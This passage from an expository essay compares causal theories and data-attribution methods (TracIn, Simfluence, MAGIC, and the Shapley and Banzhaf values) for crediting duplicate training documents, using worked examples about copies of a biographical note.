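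The sufficient set has to be minimal, meaning that removing any member would make it insufficient. Without this requirement, every document in the corpus would count as a cause of the model's answer. The recipe, for example, would count because a set containing it and one copy is sufficient. In terms of credit, a document counts as a cause if its marginal contribution to at least one set is positive, even if its marginal contribution to the full corpus is zero.

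Mackie reached different verdicts. Schaffer reads the non-redundancy clause in Mackie's 1965 paper as requiring a cause to appear in every minimal sufficient set that actually occurred, not just one. Neither rock does, since the other rock forms such a set by itself, so this version implies collectivism. This version also reduces to the leave-one-out test. If document i belongs to every minimal sufficient set, no set without i is sufficient, and removing i changes the answer. The choice between "some set" and "every set" therefore determines whether all n copies are causes or none are.

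Halpern complained in 2008 that the NESS test lacks a clear definition of "sufficient". We can define it for documents by retraining, but only after choosing a cutoff. In the original Doss example, v was 0.70 with one document and 0.90 with two. One document is therefore sufficient if the model has to give the right town a probability of at least 0.5, but two are needed if the cutoff is 0.8.

A yes-or-no standard also ignores partial contributions. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Julie's dose is sufficient alone and Jane's is not, so Jane's is never a necessary part of a sufficient set and does not count as a cause under the NESS test. The result would be the same if Jane had given 99 percent of a lethal dose, and Dyrkolbotn expects most people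 to find that unacceptable. Similarly, a web page that only hints at Doss's birthplace would not count as a cause if the corpus also contained a full biography.

### Changing other factors or holding them fixed

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more formal approach that describes a situation with variables and equations. For the two rocks, the equation is that the window shatters if rock 1 or rock 2 hits it. An analyst then sets some of the variables and works out what would follow. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three versions of their definition of a cause. All three require that the cause and the effect both happened, and that the cause has no unnecessary parts. Without the second requirement, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping it and sneezing would also count as a cause.

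The versions differ in what else the analyst may change. In the original version from 2001, the analyst may set other variables to values they did not actually have, within certain limits. To test whether rock 1 is a cause, we suppose that nobody threw rock 2. In that situation, which Halpern and Pearl call a contingency, the window shatters only if rock 1 hits it. So rock 1 is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is rock 2.

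In the modified version from 2015, the analyst may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Rock 2 was thrown, so if that is held fixed, the window would break even without rock 1. The window stays intact only if neither rock is thrown, so the two throws together are the cause, and each throw is only part of a cause.

For training data, each of the n copies is a cause under the original definition, but under the modified definition only all n copies together are a cause. The recipe isn't part of that cause, or of any other, because adding it to the group would give the group an unnecessary member. When the model needs several mentions, a group smaller than the full set can be a cause. If the corpus has ten documents and the model needs five of them, any six form a cause, because removing six leaves only four. There are 210 such groups, and every document belongs to some of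 them.

Halpern considers it an advantage that the modified definition separates redundancy from joint necessity. In the earlier example, the model needs both documents to name Doss's country of birth, so each is a cause by itself under both definitions. If the two documents are copies instead, each is still a cause under the original definition, but only the pair is a cause under the modified one. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) chose the modified definition in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* partly because it is easier to check. Their algorithm finds every cause in a given causal model, and they showed that it is practical for up to 15 variables, far fewer than the number of documents in a corpus.

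The verdict also depends on which variables the analyst includes. In Halpern's example, lightning and an arsonist's match are each sufficient to start a forest fire. The causal model could have separate variables for a fire from lightning alone, a fire from the match alone, and a fire from both. If the first two are held at their actual value, "no", removing either the lightning or the match prevents the fire, so each is a cause even under the modified definition. If the analyst adds only the variable for a fire from the match alone, lightning is a cause and the match isn't even part of one. Halpern considers this an advantage because the choice of variables shows which details the analyst cares about. But two analysts can therefore agree on every result of retraining and still disagree about the causes.

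The result also depends on whether each variable represents a publisher or a single copy. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river and a second dumps 60, and the fish die. Similarly, suppose that two publishers post 100 and 60 copies of a page, and that a model learns the page's content only if it trains on at least 80. If each publisher is one variable, removing the first leaves 60 copies and removing the second leaves 100. Under the modified definition, the first publisher is therefore a cause and the second is not even part of one. Under the original definition, the second is also a cause if the first could have posted, for example, 50 copies. If each copy is a variable, any 81 of the 160 copies form a cause under the modified definition, because removing them leaves only 79. Every copy from the second publisher is then part of a cause,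 although the publisher is not part of one when it is treated as a single variable.

### Do these contingencies admit too much?

If analysts may change facts that aren't in question, they can make almost anything decisive. Mark Hopkins and Pearl used an example of this against the original definition. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. If B had fired and C had not, the prisoner's death would have depended on A loading the gun. Under the original definition, A's loading is therefore a cause of the actual death, even though B never fired. Halpern and Pearl tightened the definition in 2005 to exclude this case.

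Hitchcock discusses a harder case by Eric Hiddleston. An assassin decides at the last moment not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote, and the victim survives. The antidote would have been decisive if the assassin had used the poison, so even the 2005 version counts it as a cause of survival, although the victim was never in danger. The victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison, which is the same equation as for the two rocks. A rule based only on the equation therefore cannot count each rock as a cause and exclude the antidote.

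Halpern's 2008 paper therefore ranks situations by how normal they are and disregards contingencies less normal than what actually happened. Under the modified definition, the antidote and the assassin's restraint are a cause together, but the antidote isn't a cause alone. Halpern finds this fairly reasonable, though he admits that intuitions may differ.

Elections give another odd result. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, the two people who voted for B are not causes of A's victory. Under the original and 2005 versions, they become causes if a third candidate, C, runs and gets no votes. To see why, suppose eight of A's supporters switch to C, so that A has nine votes and C has eight. If one of B's supporters also switched to C, A and C would tie, so A's victory now depends on that person's vote for B.

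Retraining on subsets of a corpus avoids all three problems because it only removes documents. The document equivalent of the antidote is a page that corrects a false rumor about Doss's birthplace, in a corpus that doesn't contain the rumor. Under the original definition, we could imagine adding a page with the rumor, which would make the correction a cause of the model not repeating it. But v(S) covers only documents that were actually in the corpus. The model gets the birthplace right with or without the correction, so the correction gets no credit. The other two examples also depend on an event that never happened, a shot by B or votes for C. If we can only remove documents, and more documents never make the answer worse, the original Halpern-Pearl definition identifies the same causes as the NESS test.

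### Leaving the other copies open

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, defines causation without starting from intuitions about examples. He uses models in which the same causes can have more than one possible outcome. To test for causation, he simplifies the model by deleting some of its arrows, each of which represents one variable's influence on another. Where an arrow is deleted, the outcome may be anything the deleted influence could have produced. The simplification is allowed only if the remaining influences still guarantee what actually happened. An event is a cause if, in some simplified model, the effect might not have occurred without it.

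When Beckers applies the definition to Suzy and Billy, only Suzy's throw is a cause. The same steps make each of two simultaneous throws a cause. If we delete the arrow from rock 2, the window is certain to shatter when rock 1 hits it, and may or may not shatter otherwise. For documents, we delete the arrows from all copies but one. The language model is then certain to answer correctly if it trains on that copy, and might not otherwise, so every copy is a cause. The recipe has no arrow to the answer, so it is not a cause. The simplified causal model leaves open what the other copies do and, as in Mackie's theory, does not assume they are absent.

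Real training involves chance, which is a difficulty for a definition based on what might have happened. Removing even the recipe slightly changes the course of a training run, and the changed run might have failed to learn Doss's birthplace. An analyst who draws an arrow from the recipe for that reason would have to call the recipe a cause. To distinguish it from the copies, the analyst needs to know how much each document changes the probability that the model learns the birthplace. Beckers's models record only which outcomes are possible, and he leaves probabilities to future work.

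| Theory | Each of the n copies (n ≥ 2) | The recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| INUS or NESS, in some minimal sufficient set | Cause | Not a cause |
| INUS, in every minimal sufficient set | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Original Halpern-Pearl definition | Cause | Not a cause |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl definition | Part of a cause | Not part of a cause |
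| Dependence in a simplified model | Cause | Not a cause |

### Degrees of responsibility

None of these theories gives the copies a number. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, measure the strength of a cause by considering every possible state of the other factors at once, with equal weight for each, much as the Banzhaf value weighs sets of examples. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, instead look for the smallest change that would make a factor decisive. They define its degree of responsibility as

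1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other factors that have to change before the effect depends on this one. A factor that is already decisive has k = 0 and a degree of 1. A factor that isn't a cause under the original Halpern-Pearl definition has a degree of 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote is decisive, but any one of them would have been if five other voters had switched sides, making the result 6 to 5. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In an election that ended 6 to 5, each of the six people who voted for the winner has a degree of responsibility of 1.

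Chockler and Halpern also apply the measure to checking computer programs. If a program must meet a condition at some point and meets it in three separate states, each state has a degree of 1/3. A low degree can be a sign of unnecessary repetition, or of a system that would survive several failures. The measure extends easily to training documents. To make one of n sufficient copies decisive, we have to remove the other n − 1, so each copy has a degree of 1/n. Each of the ten Doss documents therefore has a degree of 1/10, and the recipe has a degree of 0.

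| Case | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of 6 to 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Vote of 11 to 0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| Two rocks hitting together | 1 | 1/2 |
| n copies, one is enough | n − 1 | 1/n |
| Ten documents, the model needs five | 5 | 1/6 |

The n degrees of 1/n add up to 1, as shares of a payment would, but only because one copy is enough. The eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6, and those of the six voters in the close election add up to 6. If the model needs five of the ten documents, their degrees add up to 10/6. The cutoff also affects the degrees. With the original Doss values and a cutoff of 0.8, the model needs two documents, so k is 8 and each document has a degree of 1/9.

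The measure also counts how many factors have to change, but not how large they are. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates this with voters who control blocks of votes and may split them. A voter with a single vote can have a degree of 1/2 even when another voter controls 1,000. If one publisher posts nine copies of the Doss note and another posts one, each publisher has a degree of 1/2, because removing either one makes the other decisive. If each document is treated as a separate factor instead, each copy has a degree of 1/10, so the first publisher's copies total 9/10 and the second's 1/10.

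A score of 1/10 can also come from uncertainty. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame is a person's expected degree of responsibility, given what they know. Ten documents could likewise get 1/10 each because all ten had the same role, or because the model learned the fact from only one of them and nobody knows which.

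## What if the first copy taught the model and the later ones added nothing?

The theories in the last section treated all the copies alike, but a model trains on documents in sequence and may have learned Doss's birthplace before it reaches the later copies. The first copy would then be like Suzy's rock, and a later copy like Billy's, which would have hit the bottle if hers had not already shattered it.

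### Early and late preemption

In early preemption, the backup never acts. Hitchcock gives the example of an assassin who poisons a victim's coffee while an accomplice stands by, ready to do it if the assassin doesn't. In late preemption, the backup does act, but the effect happens before the backup can make a difference. Suppose two people poison the coffee, one with a poison that kills within an hour and the other with a poison that takes between one and two hours. The victim drinks it at noon and is dead by one o'clock. The case of Suzy and Billy is also an example of late preemption.

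The counterfactual test identifies no cause in either case, because the victim would have died anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption led Lewis to revise his theory radically. Early preemption can be handled fairly simply by holding the backup's actual behavior fixed. If the assassin had not poisoned the coffee, and the accomplice had still not poisoned it, the victim would have lived.

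This doesn't work directly for late preemption, because the slow poison was in the cup. Hitchcock therefore treats being dead at one o'clock and being dead at two as separate facts, and only the fast poison makes a difference to being dead at one. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) instead removes the preempted later actions before testing whether the effect depended on the earlier one.

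Both kinds can occur with training data. If a deduplication tool keeps the first copy and deletes the rest, the deleted copies are idle backups, as in early preemption. If all the copies survive, the model trains on each of them, but the later ones may add little. Hitchcock describes a close parallel in which two bodyguards each add an antidote to poisoned coffee. The first dose neutralizes the poison, so the second has nothing left to neutralize.

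### Three copies in sequence

Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0 and should be 1. Each copy moves it 90 percent of the remaining distance, and v is the parameter's final value.

| Copy | Parameter afterward | Credit for the step | Effect of removing only this copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Second | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Third | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

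Any two copies take the parameter to 0.99, so removing any one of the three lowers it by 0.009. The step credits add up to the group effect of 0.999, while the three removal effects add up to only 0.027.

Step credit holds the other copies' steps fixed, while the removal effect lets them change. If the first copy is missing and the others still take their actual steps of 0.09 and 0.009, the parameter ends at 0.099. That is 0.9 lower than before, which equals the first copy's step credit. But in a real retraining run, the second copy would start with the parameter at 0 and move it by 0.9. Step credit therefore measures what a copy did in the actual run, and the removal effect measures how the finished model would differ without it. An engineer reconstructing how the model learned the birthplace needs step credit, while one handling a deletion request needs the removal effect.

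The first copy's share of the credit depends on the size of the training steps. If each of three copies closes 10 percent of the remaining gap, the step credits are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, and removing any one copy lowers the total by 0.081. In pretraining experiments by Wei and colleagues, memorization kept rising over many copies, so credit for exact wording would probably be spread over a number of early copies. A short fact might need fewer.

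### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, turned step credit into an attribution method called TracIn. In its ideal form, the model trains on one example at a time. The analyst measures the loss on a query before and after each step, and credits the drop to the example used in that step. These credits add up to the total drop in loss over the run. Pruthi and colleagues consider this better than a removal test when the data contain copies, because the remaining copies can hide the effect of removing one. Guu and colleagues object that the ideal version tends to credit whichever redundant example came first, and hides the equal value of the later ones.

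The ideal version is impractical because the analyst must choose the query before training. Real training also uses batches of many examples at once, and there is no obvious way to divide a drop in loss among them. Pruthi and colleagues therefore estimate each example's share from gradients, and use only a few saved versions of the model, called checkpoints. The score of training example z for query q is

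sum over checkpoints of η · ∇L(z) · ∇L(q)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, and both gradients come from the same checkpoint.

This formula evaluates every example at every checkpoint, regardless of when the model trained on it, so identical copies get identical scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that in the ideal version, the copies' scores would almost certainly differ, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. TracIn began as a way to follow the training run, but the version people use doesn't show which copy taught the model. It would even give the same score to a copy that was never in the training data. Pruthi and colleagues accept this and interpret the score as the effect an example would have had if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint.

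The scores also depend heavily on which checkpoints are used. In the three-copy example, if the loss is half the squared distance from 1 and the learning rate is 0.9, every copy scores 0.9 at a checkpoint from before training and 0.0000009 at one from the end. Pruthi and colleagues found that checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly were more informative than evenly spaced ones. If the model learned Doss's birthplace early, scores from late checkpoints would show almost no trace of that learning.

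### Simfluence

Guu and colleagues' Simfluence predicts how the loss on a query would change over a training run with any chosen sequence of examples. Its main version uses the formula

loss after the step = α · (loss before the step) + β

The factor α and the amount β depend on the examples in that step, and the simulator learns them from earlier training runs. Suppose two redundant examples both have α = 0.5 and β = 0. If the loss starts at 100, the first to arrive lowers it by 50 and the second lowers it by another 25. Reversing the order would swap these drops. Because both examples have the same α, the simulator treats them as equally useful and attributes the difference entirely to timing. It can also predict that the loss would end at 50 if either example were removed and stay at 100 if both were.

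The same approach works for the three-copy example, where each copy cuts the remaining error to a tenth of its previous size. If v counted these tenfold reductions, every copy would get a step credit of 1 and a removal effect of 1. Preemption and masking would both disappear, because this v has no ceiling.

To test the simulator, Guu and colleagues fine-tuned a small part of a 3-billion-parameter language model on two reasoning tasks. They used the simulator to predict how test questions would rank by final loss in new runs. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.89 on both tasks. A version with only fixed amounts, which corresponds to ideal TracIn, reached 0.79 on one task and 0.54 on the other. When they fine-tuned whole models, the full simulator's correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81 across models and tasks, and a version with only factors sometimes did better.

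These results support including a factor, but they don't show that the simulator can detect copies. It tracks only the current loss, not what the model has learned, so after one copy of the Doss note has halved the loss, it predicts the same further drop from another copy as from an unrelated document with the same α. Fitting the simulator also requires several training runs. Guu and colleagues used 32 runs per setting, with pools of 100 to 1,536 examples. That many pretraining runs would take far too much compute.

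### MAGIC and removal from a particular run

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, also follows the training run, but it estimates removal effects. With every random choice fixed, it works backward from the final model through each training step. At each step it calculates how a slight change in an example's weight would have affected the final result, including through changes to later steps.

In the three-copy example, MAGIC gives every copy a credit of exactly 0.009. The first copy moves the parameter by 0.9, but if it were removed, the two later copies would each close 90 percent of the remaining gap, so only a hundredth of its effect survives. The third copy moves the parameter by 0.009, and no later copy reduces that effect. A method can therefore follow every step of a run and still give the first copy no more credit than the later ones.

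Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, use an approximation to derive a similar result for neural networks. They study the effect of removing an example from one training step. If many documents about quantum computing come later in training, an early document on the subject has less influence on the final model, because the model could learn the same things from the later ones.

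Identical copies get equal scores in the three-copy example only because every step closes the same share of the gap. In real training, timing can matter even when credit is measured by removal. Wang and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter language model and estimated each batch's average influence on the final model. Influence was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually toward the end. By this measure, a copy in the middle of training might count for less than one near the end. But these estimates are averages over ordinary batches, and the study did not compare copies of the same document.

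MAGIC's scores for the three copies add up to only 0.027, so they still don't measure the group effect. Ilyas and Engstrom found that its predictions were near-perfect when they removed small random subsets of the data, but less accurate when they removed as much as 20 percent. Each query also takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

Long training runs cause further problems. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over a full run of about 30,000 steps, the calculation overflowed for 45 percent of the text blocks. Even after the overflow was fixed, the predictions were hardly better than chance, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.22. But over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99.

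Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found a related pattern in other methods that follow the training run. The error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between an example and the end of training. So the effect of removing an example is hardest to estimate for early examples, which ideal TracIn tends to favor. Many of these methods also assume a simpler training algorithm than the one developers use. When Deng and colleagues corrected this for GPT-2, the rank correlation between predicted and actual removal effects rose from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate they tried.

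### Can being first deserve anything?

Developers usually shuffle their data, so which copy of the Doss note comes first is largely chance. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that ignoring the order in a sense improves on ideal TracIn, because another run would have a different order. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) keeps the ideal score but, according to Guu and colleagues, averages it over several runs.

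Lee and colleagues found strong evidence that scores for single examples depend on the run. They scored the same text blocks in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or training algorithms. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Patterns for whole types of data did repeat across runs. In a separate test, removing all the worked arithmetic examples left the model unable to solve any of 200 test problems, while removing the same amount of random data left it able to solve 148. The particular blocks that mattered varied with the run, but the model clearly needed worked examples. (The test problems had the same format as the worked examples, which probably increased the effect.)

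On the other hand, the model people use came from one particular run. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes In-Run Data Shapley, a method that credits data for its role in that run instead of averaging over all the runs that might have happened. This fits how we judge Suzy. Luck can determine which event is the cause without making it less of a cause, so even if Suzy had thrown first only because of a coin toss, we would still say that her rock shattered the bottle and Billy's did not.

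Both answers are reasonable because they concern different uses of credit. If someone asks how this model learned Doss's birthplace, the first copy may well be the right answer, however it came to be first. Being first is a much weaker basis for payment, because the publishers did nothing to earn their places in the shuffle. Paying by step credit would be a lottery with prizes of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009. Three publishers with one copy each would have the same chance at each prize, so a developer could pay each of them the average, 0.333, which is also the credit each gets from averaging over all orders. Even if a developer places some data early or late on purpose, the publisher hasn't earned that position. The order of training also doesn't show who copied from whom.

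### Backup components inside networks

Preemption also occurs inside trained networks. To find which parts of a network produce a behavior, researchers often switch off one component at a time and check whether the output changes. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that this method systematically misses redundant causes. For example, when researchers switch off an attention head in some language models, backup heads that had contributed little take over part of its function. Researchers call a similar response the Hydra effect.

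Suppose component A produces an answer and suppresses component B, which could also have produced it. Switching off B alone changes nothing, because A is still working. According to Mueller, switching off components one at a time would reveal A, but B would show up only after A was off. That is true if B replaces A imperfectly. If B replaced A completely, switching off A alone would not change the output either, and the test would miss both.

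Mueller considers preemption easier to detect than overdetermination, because researchers can switch off the components they have already found and test the others again. With overdetermination, they may have to search over sets of components, since no single one stands out. Mueller also recommends the opposite test, which is to activate a normally inactive component and see whether it can produce the behavior. For training data, the equivalent is training on only one of the copies. Each of the three copies would move the parameter by 0.9 if used alone, including the third, which moved it by only 0.009 in the actual run.

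It is unclear how often researchers miss components for these reasons. Mueller notes that nobody had yet shown true simultaneous overdetermination in large language models, and that components with similar effects usually each add something measurable.

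## How do leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley values divide credit among copies?

An example's Shapley value is its step credit averaged over every possible order of arrival. Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 to divide what several players earn together. It has become the most prominent rule of its kind for valuing data sets, according to *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026). The leave-one-out effect and the Banzhaf value, originally a measure of voting power, belong to the same family of rules, called semivalues, but they give copies very different credit.

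### One family, three sets of weights

A semivalue is a weighted average of an example's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the set it joins. Let n be the number of training examples, and let m(c) be the average marginal contribution of example i to sets of c other examples. Then

credit of i = w(0)·m(0) + w(1)·m(1) + … + w(n − 1)·m(n − 1)

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Choosing a semivalue therefore means choosing a probability distribution over set sizes, as *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) explains.

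- The leave-one-out effect puts all the weight on the largest size, n − 1. The credit is v(N) − v(N without i).
- The Shapley value gives every size the same weight, 1/n. Written over single sets, it is the sum, over all sets S of other examples, of |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i in a random order.
- The Banzhaf value gives every set the same weight. It is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ times the sum of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all S. Medium-sized sets are the most numerous, so sizes near half of the data count most.

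In the ridge example with ten copies, each copy gets a credit of 0.0091 under leave-one-out, 0.036 under the Banzhaf value and 0.091 under the Shapley value. Only the Shapley credits add up to the group effect of 0.909. The Banzhaf credits add up to 40 percent of it, and the leave-one-out credits to 10 percent.

### What the axioms require

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies the following four conditions, or axioms:

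- Symmetry: two examples that would add the same amount to every set get the same credit. Exact copies therefore always get equal credit.
- Efficiency: the credits add up to the total, which is the difference between v with all the data and v with none.
- Null player: an example that never changes v gets nothing. The soup recipe is a null player for questions about Doss.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two measurements, an example's credit is the sum of its credits for each. A developer can compute credit for Doss's birthplace and her birth year separately and add them.

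All semivalues satisfy symmetry, linearity and the null-player condition, but only the Shapley value also satisfies efficiency, which requires the credits to add up to the total value. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, give two reasons why machine learning may not need efficiency. The first is that the value function is usually a performance score rather than a sum of money, so the credits don't have to add up to it. The second is that someone looking for mislabeled examples needs only a ranking. Neither reason applies to a developer who has a fixed fee to divide among publishers.

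The Banzhaf value satisfies a condition on merging players instead of efficiency. Han and colleagues cite a 1988 result by Ehud Lehrer showing that when two players merge into one, the merged player's Banzhaf value equals the sum of their separate values. Likewise, if a seller splits into two, the two new sellers' values add up to the original seller's.

### When the model needs several copies

Suppose the model answers correctly (v = 1) if it trains on at least t of ten interchangeable documents, and incorrectly (v = 0) otherwise. Adding a document changes v only if exactly t − 1 of the other nine are present. There are 512 possible sets of those nine, so the Banzhaf value is the number of sets of size t − 1 divided by 512, which is 84/512 for t = 4. The last column of the table gives the degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other documents that must be removed to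 make this one decisive.

| Copies needed (t) | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/512 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| 4 | 0 | 84/512 | 1/10 | 1/7 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/512 | 1/10 | 1 |

Leave-one-out gives a document credit only if removing that document alone changes the model's behavior. This suits a deletion request, but the credit jumps from 0 to 1 as t goes from 9 to 10.

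A document's Banzhaf value is the probability that adding it produces the behavior when a coin flip determines whether each of the other nine is present. The number present is most likely to be four or five, so credit peaks at 126/512, about a quarter, when the model needs five or six documents. A document gets the same low credit when one copy is enough as when all ten are necessary, even though removing one document has no effect in the first case and eliminates the behavior in the second.

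The Shapley value is 1/10 in every row, because a total of 1 is split equally among ten identical documents. It therefore can't be used to tell redundancy from joint necessity. This isn't a drawback when dividing a fee, because the publishers' roles are identical whatever t is.

Responsibility rises steadily with t, and rewards documents for being close to decisive. It equals the Shapley value only when one copy is enough.

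Real values of v rise more gradually. In the original Doss example, each document has a Shapley value of 0.093, a tenth of the group effect. Each document's Banzhaf value is below 0.02, because most random sets already include several of the other documents.

### Training on random halves of the data

Researchers who measure influence by training on random halves of the data are estimating Banzhaf values, whether or not they use the name. Suppose they include each example in each training run with probability one half, independently of the rest. They then take the average v of the models trained on example i and subtract the average v of the models trained without it. The other examples form a uniformly random set S in both cases, so the result estimates

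average of v(S ∪ {i}) − average of v(S)

This is the Banzhaf value, because the difference of two averages equals the average difference. Wang and Jia use this identity to build an estimator that reuses each training run for every example, which reduces the number of runs by a factor of n compared with estimating each example's marginal contributions separately. They also prove that no way of sampling sets makes the same subtraction yield the Shapley value.

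Equal weights also make the Banzhaf value less sensitive to chance differences between training runs. Wang and Jia valued 20 images from CIFAR-10 five times, changing only the randomness of training. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for the leave-one-out effect. They also proved that, among all semivalues, the Banzhaf value tolerates the most noise in v before two examples with clearly different values can swap ranks.

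If researchers use a biased coin, including each example with probability p, the same subtraction gives a different semivalue, which puts most of its weight on sets containing about a fraction p of the data. As p approaches 1, this semivalue approaches the leave-one-out effect. Averaging it over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. Feldman and Zhang used a similar measure that puts all the weight on one set size.

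If each of ten copies is included in the training set independently with probability p, and one copy is enough, a copy's credit is (1 − p)⁹, the probability that the other nine are absent. This is only 0.002 at p = 0.5 (the Banzhaf value), but it averages 1/10 over all p (the Shapley value). Most of a copy's Shapley credit therefore comes from small training sets, where the other copies are likely to be missing.

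In the GPT-Neo experiment in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, five versions of a record each had about 0.35 of a unique record's self-influence. Under the half-sampling identity, each would have kept only 1/16 if the versions were fully interchangeable, and an equal split of one record's credit would have given each 1/5. Together, the five versions therefore received more credit than a single unique record would have.

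Suppose a record had the same effect as a unique one in the one case in 16 where all the other versions were absent, and a fraction r of that effect, on average, in the other 15. Then (1 + 15r)/16 = 0.35, so r is about 0.31. A record thus kept nearly a third of its effect, on average, when the model also trained on at least one near-duplicate. Part of this may come from the random token in each edited version, which the model could not learn from the other versions. Near-duplicates are therefore only partial substitutes when v is the loss on exact wording.

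### Sellers who submit their data twice

Semivalue methods assume that the units of data are fixed before valuation begins, as *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) points out. A seller can undermine this assumption by copying a file.

In *A Marketplace for Data*, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019) describe a market in which buyers pay for more accurate predictions and the market divides the money among the data sellers. They reject the leave-one-out effect because it would pay nothing to two sellers with identical data. Under the Shapley value, identical sellers A and B get 1/2 each. But if A submits a second copy, there are three identical items worth 1/3 each, so A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3. The extra copy doesn't improve the predictions, so A's gain comes entirely from B's share.

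| Copies from A (B has one) | Shapley, A | Shapley, B | Banzhaf, A | Banzhaf, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 1/10 | 9/512 | 1/512 |

Under the Banzhaf value, A gains nothing from the second copy and loses credit with each further copy. A rule is replication robust if a contributor can never raise its total credit by submitting copies of its data. Han and colleagues prove that the Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out effect have this property and the Shapley value does not. Their theorem assumes that v has diminishing returns and that a copy adds nothing to a set that already contains another copy.

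The proof compares how much weight each rule gives to small and large sets. A copy earns credit only when it joins a set that contains none of the seller's other copies. So the seller's total is still a weighted sum of its original average contributions m(c) to the other sellers' data, but the weights change.

Han and colleagues give an example with three players, in which one player adds 3 on average when it comes first, 2 when one other player is present, and 1 when both are. The Shapley value weights each of these contributions by 1/3, so the player receives 2. If the player adds a copy of itself, the weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the player and its copy together receive 2.33. The weights still add up to 1, but they shift toward small sets, where diminishing returns make contributions larger. They shift because a player with more copies is likely to have one arrive earlier in a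 random order. The first extra copy brings the largest gain, and as more copies are added the total approaches 3, which is what the player would contribute alone.

The Banzhaf weights in this example are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the first extra copy leaves them unchanged. This is Lehrer's merging condition in reverse. With k extra copies, every weight is (k + 1)/2ᵏ times its original size, because any of the k + 1 copies could earn credit and the probability that the other k are all absent is 1/2ᵏ. Two extra copies reduce the seller's total to 3/4 of its original value, and nine reduce it to 2 percent. The leave-one-out effect falls to zero with the first extra copy.

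The incentive to copy under the Shapley value depends on diminishing returns. If a seller's data add the same amount to every set, shifting the weights doesn't change the seller's credit, so there is no gain from copying. With complementary data, copying can reduce the seller's credit. In the earlier example, the model needs two documents together, one that names Doss's town of birth and one that names the town's country, and each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If there are ten copies of the town document, the country document completes the pair unless it arrives before all ten. It therefore gets 10/11, and the ten copies share the remaining 1/11.

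Han and colleagues also tested the theorem with neural networks trained on one land-cover data set and two image data sets. Each player held a batch of data, and one player added copies of its batch. That player's share of the credit grew under the Shapley value in every setting, but not under the Banzhaf value. The leave-one-out effect was sensitive to the randomness of training. Each experiment had only three to five honest players, so the results don't show how the rules behave across thousands of websites.

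Lightly edited copies can weaken the guarantee. If an edited copy adds at most ε to a set that already contains another version, Han and colleagues show that editing k + 1 versions earns the seller at most (k + 1)ε more than exact copies would. This bound is useful only when ε is small, and in the GPT-Neo experiment a further version kept nearly a third of its effect. For the loss on one of the five texts, the second most influential version had roughly three quarters as much influence as the text itself. If the other three versions had nearly as much influence, all five together would earn about 1.4 times the Banzhaf credit of a single unique record. A publisher could then gain by posting several edited versions, even under a rule robust to exact copies.

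### The price of robustness

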